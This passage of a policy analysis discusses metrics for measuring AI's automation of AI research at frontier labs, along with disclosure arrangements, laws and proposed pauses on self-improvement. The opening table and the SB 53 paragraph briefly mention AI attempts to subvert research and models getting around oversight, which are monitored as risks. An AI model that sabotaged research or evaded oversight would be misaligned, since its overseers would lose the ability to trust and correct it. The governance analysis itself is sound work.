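| Operational | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Little | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | Number and performance of researchers | Human part of research effort | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | Distribution of compute | Experiments and AI labour | Moderate to high | High |
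| Organisational | Capital share of research spending | Weights for combining people and compute | High | Moderate |
| Organisational | Actions that AI may take without approval | Weak sign of automation | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Some of the metrics are expensive to collect. Trials require skilled people to do the same work as the AI. Measuring compute efficiency properly may require a company to train extra models that it will never use. Counting attempts at subversion requires a monitoring system good enough to detect them. The capital share is cheaper to collect because a company could calculate it from accounts that it already keeps for budgeting and tax.

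Chan and colleagues ask the companies to collect most of the data. They want governments to set up confidential reporting, and suggest starting with the distribution of compute, the capital share, AI's role in high-stakes decisions and attempts at subversion. Independent organisations could estimate headcounts and compute from public sources, design surveys, and write time-tracking software for the companies to use.

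### Money, chips, people and hours

The *capital share* is the percentage of research and development spending that goes to compute. A laboratory that spends $600 million on compute and $400 million on everything else has a capital share of 60%. Spending another $250 million on compute would raise the share to 68%, whether that compute ran AI researchers or a larger training run. If instead the price of the original compute halved, the share would fall to 43% without any change in how people worked.

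The capital share is therefore a poor measure of automation on its own. It is more useful as a weight for combining growth in staff and compute into growth in research effort, as in the economists' wish list. Final training runs don't count as research effort, so a company would need to report the share with and without them.

The *distribution of compute* is how a company divides its computing power among what Chan and colleagues list as experiments, evaluation, several stages of training, running AI for the company's own research, and serving customers. If internal use of AI grows ninefold while customer use triples, AI is probably doing more of the research, but if both triple, the company has probably just grown. The ratio of internal to customer use would also rise if the company lost customers, and internal use could fall if a new model did the same work with half the compute.

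Companies already track their compute closely, so most of the extra work is sorting it by use. Chan and colleagues propose software that labels each job on the company's machines and each conversation with an internal agent. Two companies could still label the same work differently. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces answers to practice problems, and one company might count this as training while another counts it as running AI.

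*Headcount* should cover researchers by team and seniority, and exclude staff who build products or work in areas such as marketing. OpenAI uses a broader definition in its figures. If a laboratory with 500 researchers reclassified 250 infrastructure engineers as researchers, its research staff would appear to grow by 50%. An analyst who took this for real growth in research effort would underestimate r.

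A drop in the number of researchers could be a sign of automation, but it might appear late. Chan and colleagues note that people may become more valuable as AI takes over the rest of the work, so companies could keep hiring until shortly before full automation. They also want companies to report how widely researchers' performance varies, using measures such as salary or compute budget. A growing gap could mean some researchers get far more out of AI than others. But salaries and compute budgets are crude measures of performance, and a researcher who has had no results for a year may be close to a breakthrough.

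*Researcher time allocation* is the share of working hours that researchers spend on each activity, such as designing experiments, writing code, instructing AI or checking its output. Software would record what is on their screens, and an AI system would sort it into categories. This would miss thinking done away from a screen, such as on a walk, and staff may object to the monitoring.

A series of these figures would show how much AI could still speed up each part of the job. In the hypothetical laboratory at the start, AI cut coding from 30% of the work to 12.5%. Eliminating the rest of the coding would make researchers only 1.14 times as fast as they are now. An analyst who used the old figure of 30% would expect them to become 1.43 times as fast.

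Even perfect records could give little warning of a sudden acceleration. If AI eliminates the time spent on 90% of the work and the rest takes as long as before, researchers become 10 times as fast. At 99%, they become 100 times as fast, so labour uplift grows tenfold while measured automation rises by only nine percentage points. Chan and colleagues warn of this problem and add that many of their metrics record automation only after it has happened.

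### Who could check the figures

The most useful data would also help competitors. Compute records show how large a company's resources are and how efficiently it uses them, and in 2024 many companies stopped publishing the compute used for their main training runs. Sarma and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, since a company that shares its figures when others don't takes all the commercial and political risk. They recommend common formats and, if necessary, agreements that governments help arrange.

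| Arrangement | What it allows others to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone can redo the calculations and compare companies | Nobody outside can compare the figures with the company's records |
| Confidential reports to government | Officials can compare companies in detail, and inspect records if the law allows it | The public has to trust the officials |
| Industry totals | Anyone can follow the pace of the whole industry | Nobody can tell which company is responsible for a change |
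| Outside assessors with access | Assessors can compare the figures with records, staff accounts and unreleased models | Readers can't repeat the work, and the company may limit access or redact results |

Industry totals protect secrets less well than they seem to, because there are few leading companies. If three of them together use 100 units of research compute, a company that uses 40 and estimates that one rival uses 35 can work out that the other uses 25.

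In its assessment of Anthropic, METR saw evidence that no outsider could have collected, but Anthropic redacted much of it, so readers can't check how METR weighed it. It might be better to give government the full figures, let assessors check them against the underlying records, and publish the growth rates. Forecasters could do a lot with growth rates alone. To estimate r, for example, they need growth rates and spending shares, but not the number of chips a company has.

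### What companies have to report

Chan and colleagues reviewed the existing legal duties in March 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from "the internal use of its frontier models," including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This covers AI systems that do research inside a company, but a company could describe its approach without giving any figure for how much AI speeds up its work. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute. This would help to estimate software progress, but it doesn't cover experiments or agents.

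The companies' safety frameworks come closer to the quantities in a forecast, but each uses a different test, so nobody could combine their thresholds into one series. Anthropic's refers to the pace of progress. OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement applies to a model that helps researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This comparison will get harder as people forget how they worked then and new staff arrive. Google DeepMind's framework recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

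In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI," while protecting security and proprietary information. It has not said which measures the law should require, but its own reports give some idea. Its November report covers spending on agents relative to labour costs, researchers' use of time, and a capability index, all of which resemble GovAI's metrics.

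Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader proposal on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and rules to pace the development of frontier AI. In Parekh's summary, companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as releases. Evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access, as bank supervisors do.

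The speed limit would make companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it. Safety and security research is exempt.

Such a rule would need a good measure of capability to decide which models count as "significantly more capable." If the threshold were a gain of 10 points on some index, a company could avoid the wait by training two models that each gained 6.

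The effect of the wait also depends on how much each new model speeds up research, which nobody outside the companies can estimate well. If a new model makes research 1.2 times as fast as the last one, a 14-day wait sets the company back about 2.3 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days sets it back 10 to 15. If the new model doubles the speed, the same waits set it back 7 days and 30 to 45 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. The six waits would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because research would continue with the older models.

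Federal legislation may be some way off. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI bills have largely stalled in the United States, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Embedded evaluators could arrive sooner. Anthropic already works with some, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for similar steps across the industry.

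### Burden, false precision and secrets

Companies could object that this reporting would take staff time away from research and safety. This is a weak objection to the organisational metrics, because finance, personnel and computing departments already hold most of the data. It is stronger for randomised trials and time tracking, which would interrupt people's work or require new software. A law could limit the burden by covering only a few companies, as Amodei proposes, and by requiring the more demanding measurements less often.

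Another objection is that official figures would look more exact than they are. Kahn, for example, described the running time of OpenAI's agents as days of "research output." Publishing each figure with its range and definition, next to others that could contradict it, would help more than publishing less, which would leave people relying on whatever figures the companies chose to release. If agent hours tripled while software efficiency kept growing at its old rate, few readers who saw both figures would conclude that research had become three times as fast.

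The risk of leaking secrets is harder to dismiss. Publishing only growth rates would hide the size of a company's resources, but the growth rate of software efficiency is itself a secret. Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of it. A rival that learned of a sudden jump would know there was something to find. Publishing after a delay would reduce the advantage to competitors but make the figures less useful for short-term forecasts. For this measure, confidential reports to government and checks by outside assessors are probably more realistic than public release.

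### A minimum to repeat every quarter

Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. METR's time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, so it would double about three times between annual reports. Seven measures would cover most of what a forecast needs, and all of them build on published proposals.

| Measure | What it would help estimate | Published basis |
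|---|---|---|
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI | Growth of research effort; r | GovAI's capital share; the economists' wish list |
| Compute by use | Research compute and AI labour | GovAI's distribution of compute |
| Research staff by role | Human labour | GovAI's headcount |
| Working time by type of task | Tasks that still limit labour uplift | GovAI's time allocation; Epoch AI's task list |
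| Training compute needed to reach fixed scores | Software progress; r | GovAI's compute efficiency |
| Managers' estimates of the value AI adds | Labour uplift | GovAI's staff survey; METR's advice on survey questions |
| Scores on an overlapping set of tests, dated by first internal use | Acceleration | GovAI's research evaluations; METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The laboratories could take spending and headcount straight from their accounts. Compute and working time need agreed categories, and measuring compute efficiency may require extra training runs. A randomised trial would be too expensive to repeat every quarter, but a laboratory could run a small one each year to check the managers' estimates.

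An interruption such as OpenAI's two-week pause in July could distort a quarterly figure, so the companies should keep monthly data and note unusual events. They will also have to change some definitions as AI takes over more of the work. They could calculate figures under both the old and new definitions for at least two quarters, so that a change of method isn't mistaken for a change in the pace of research.
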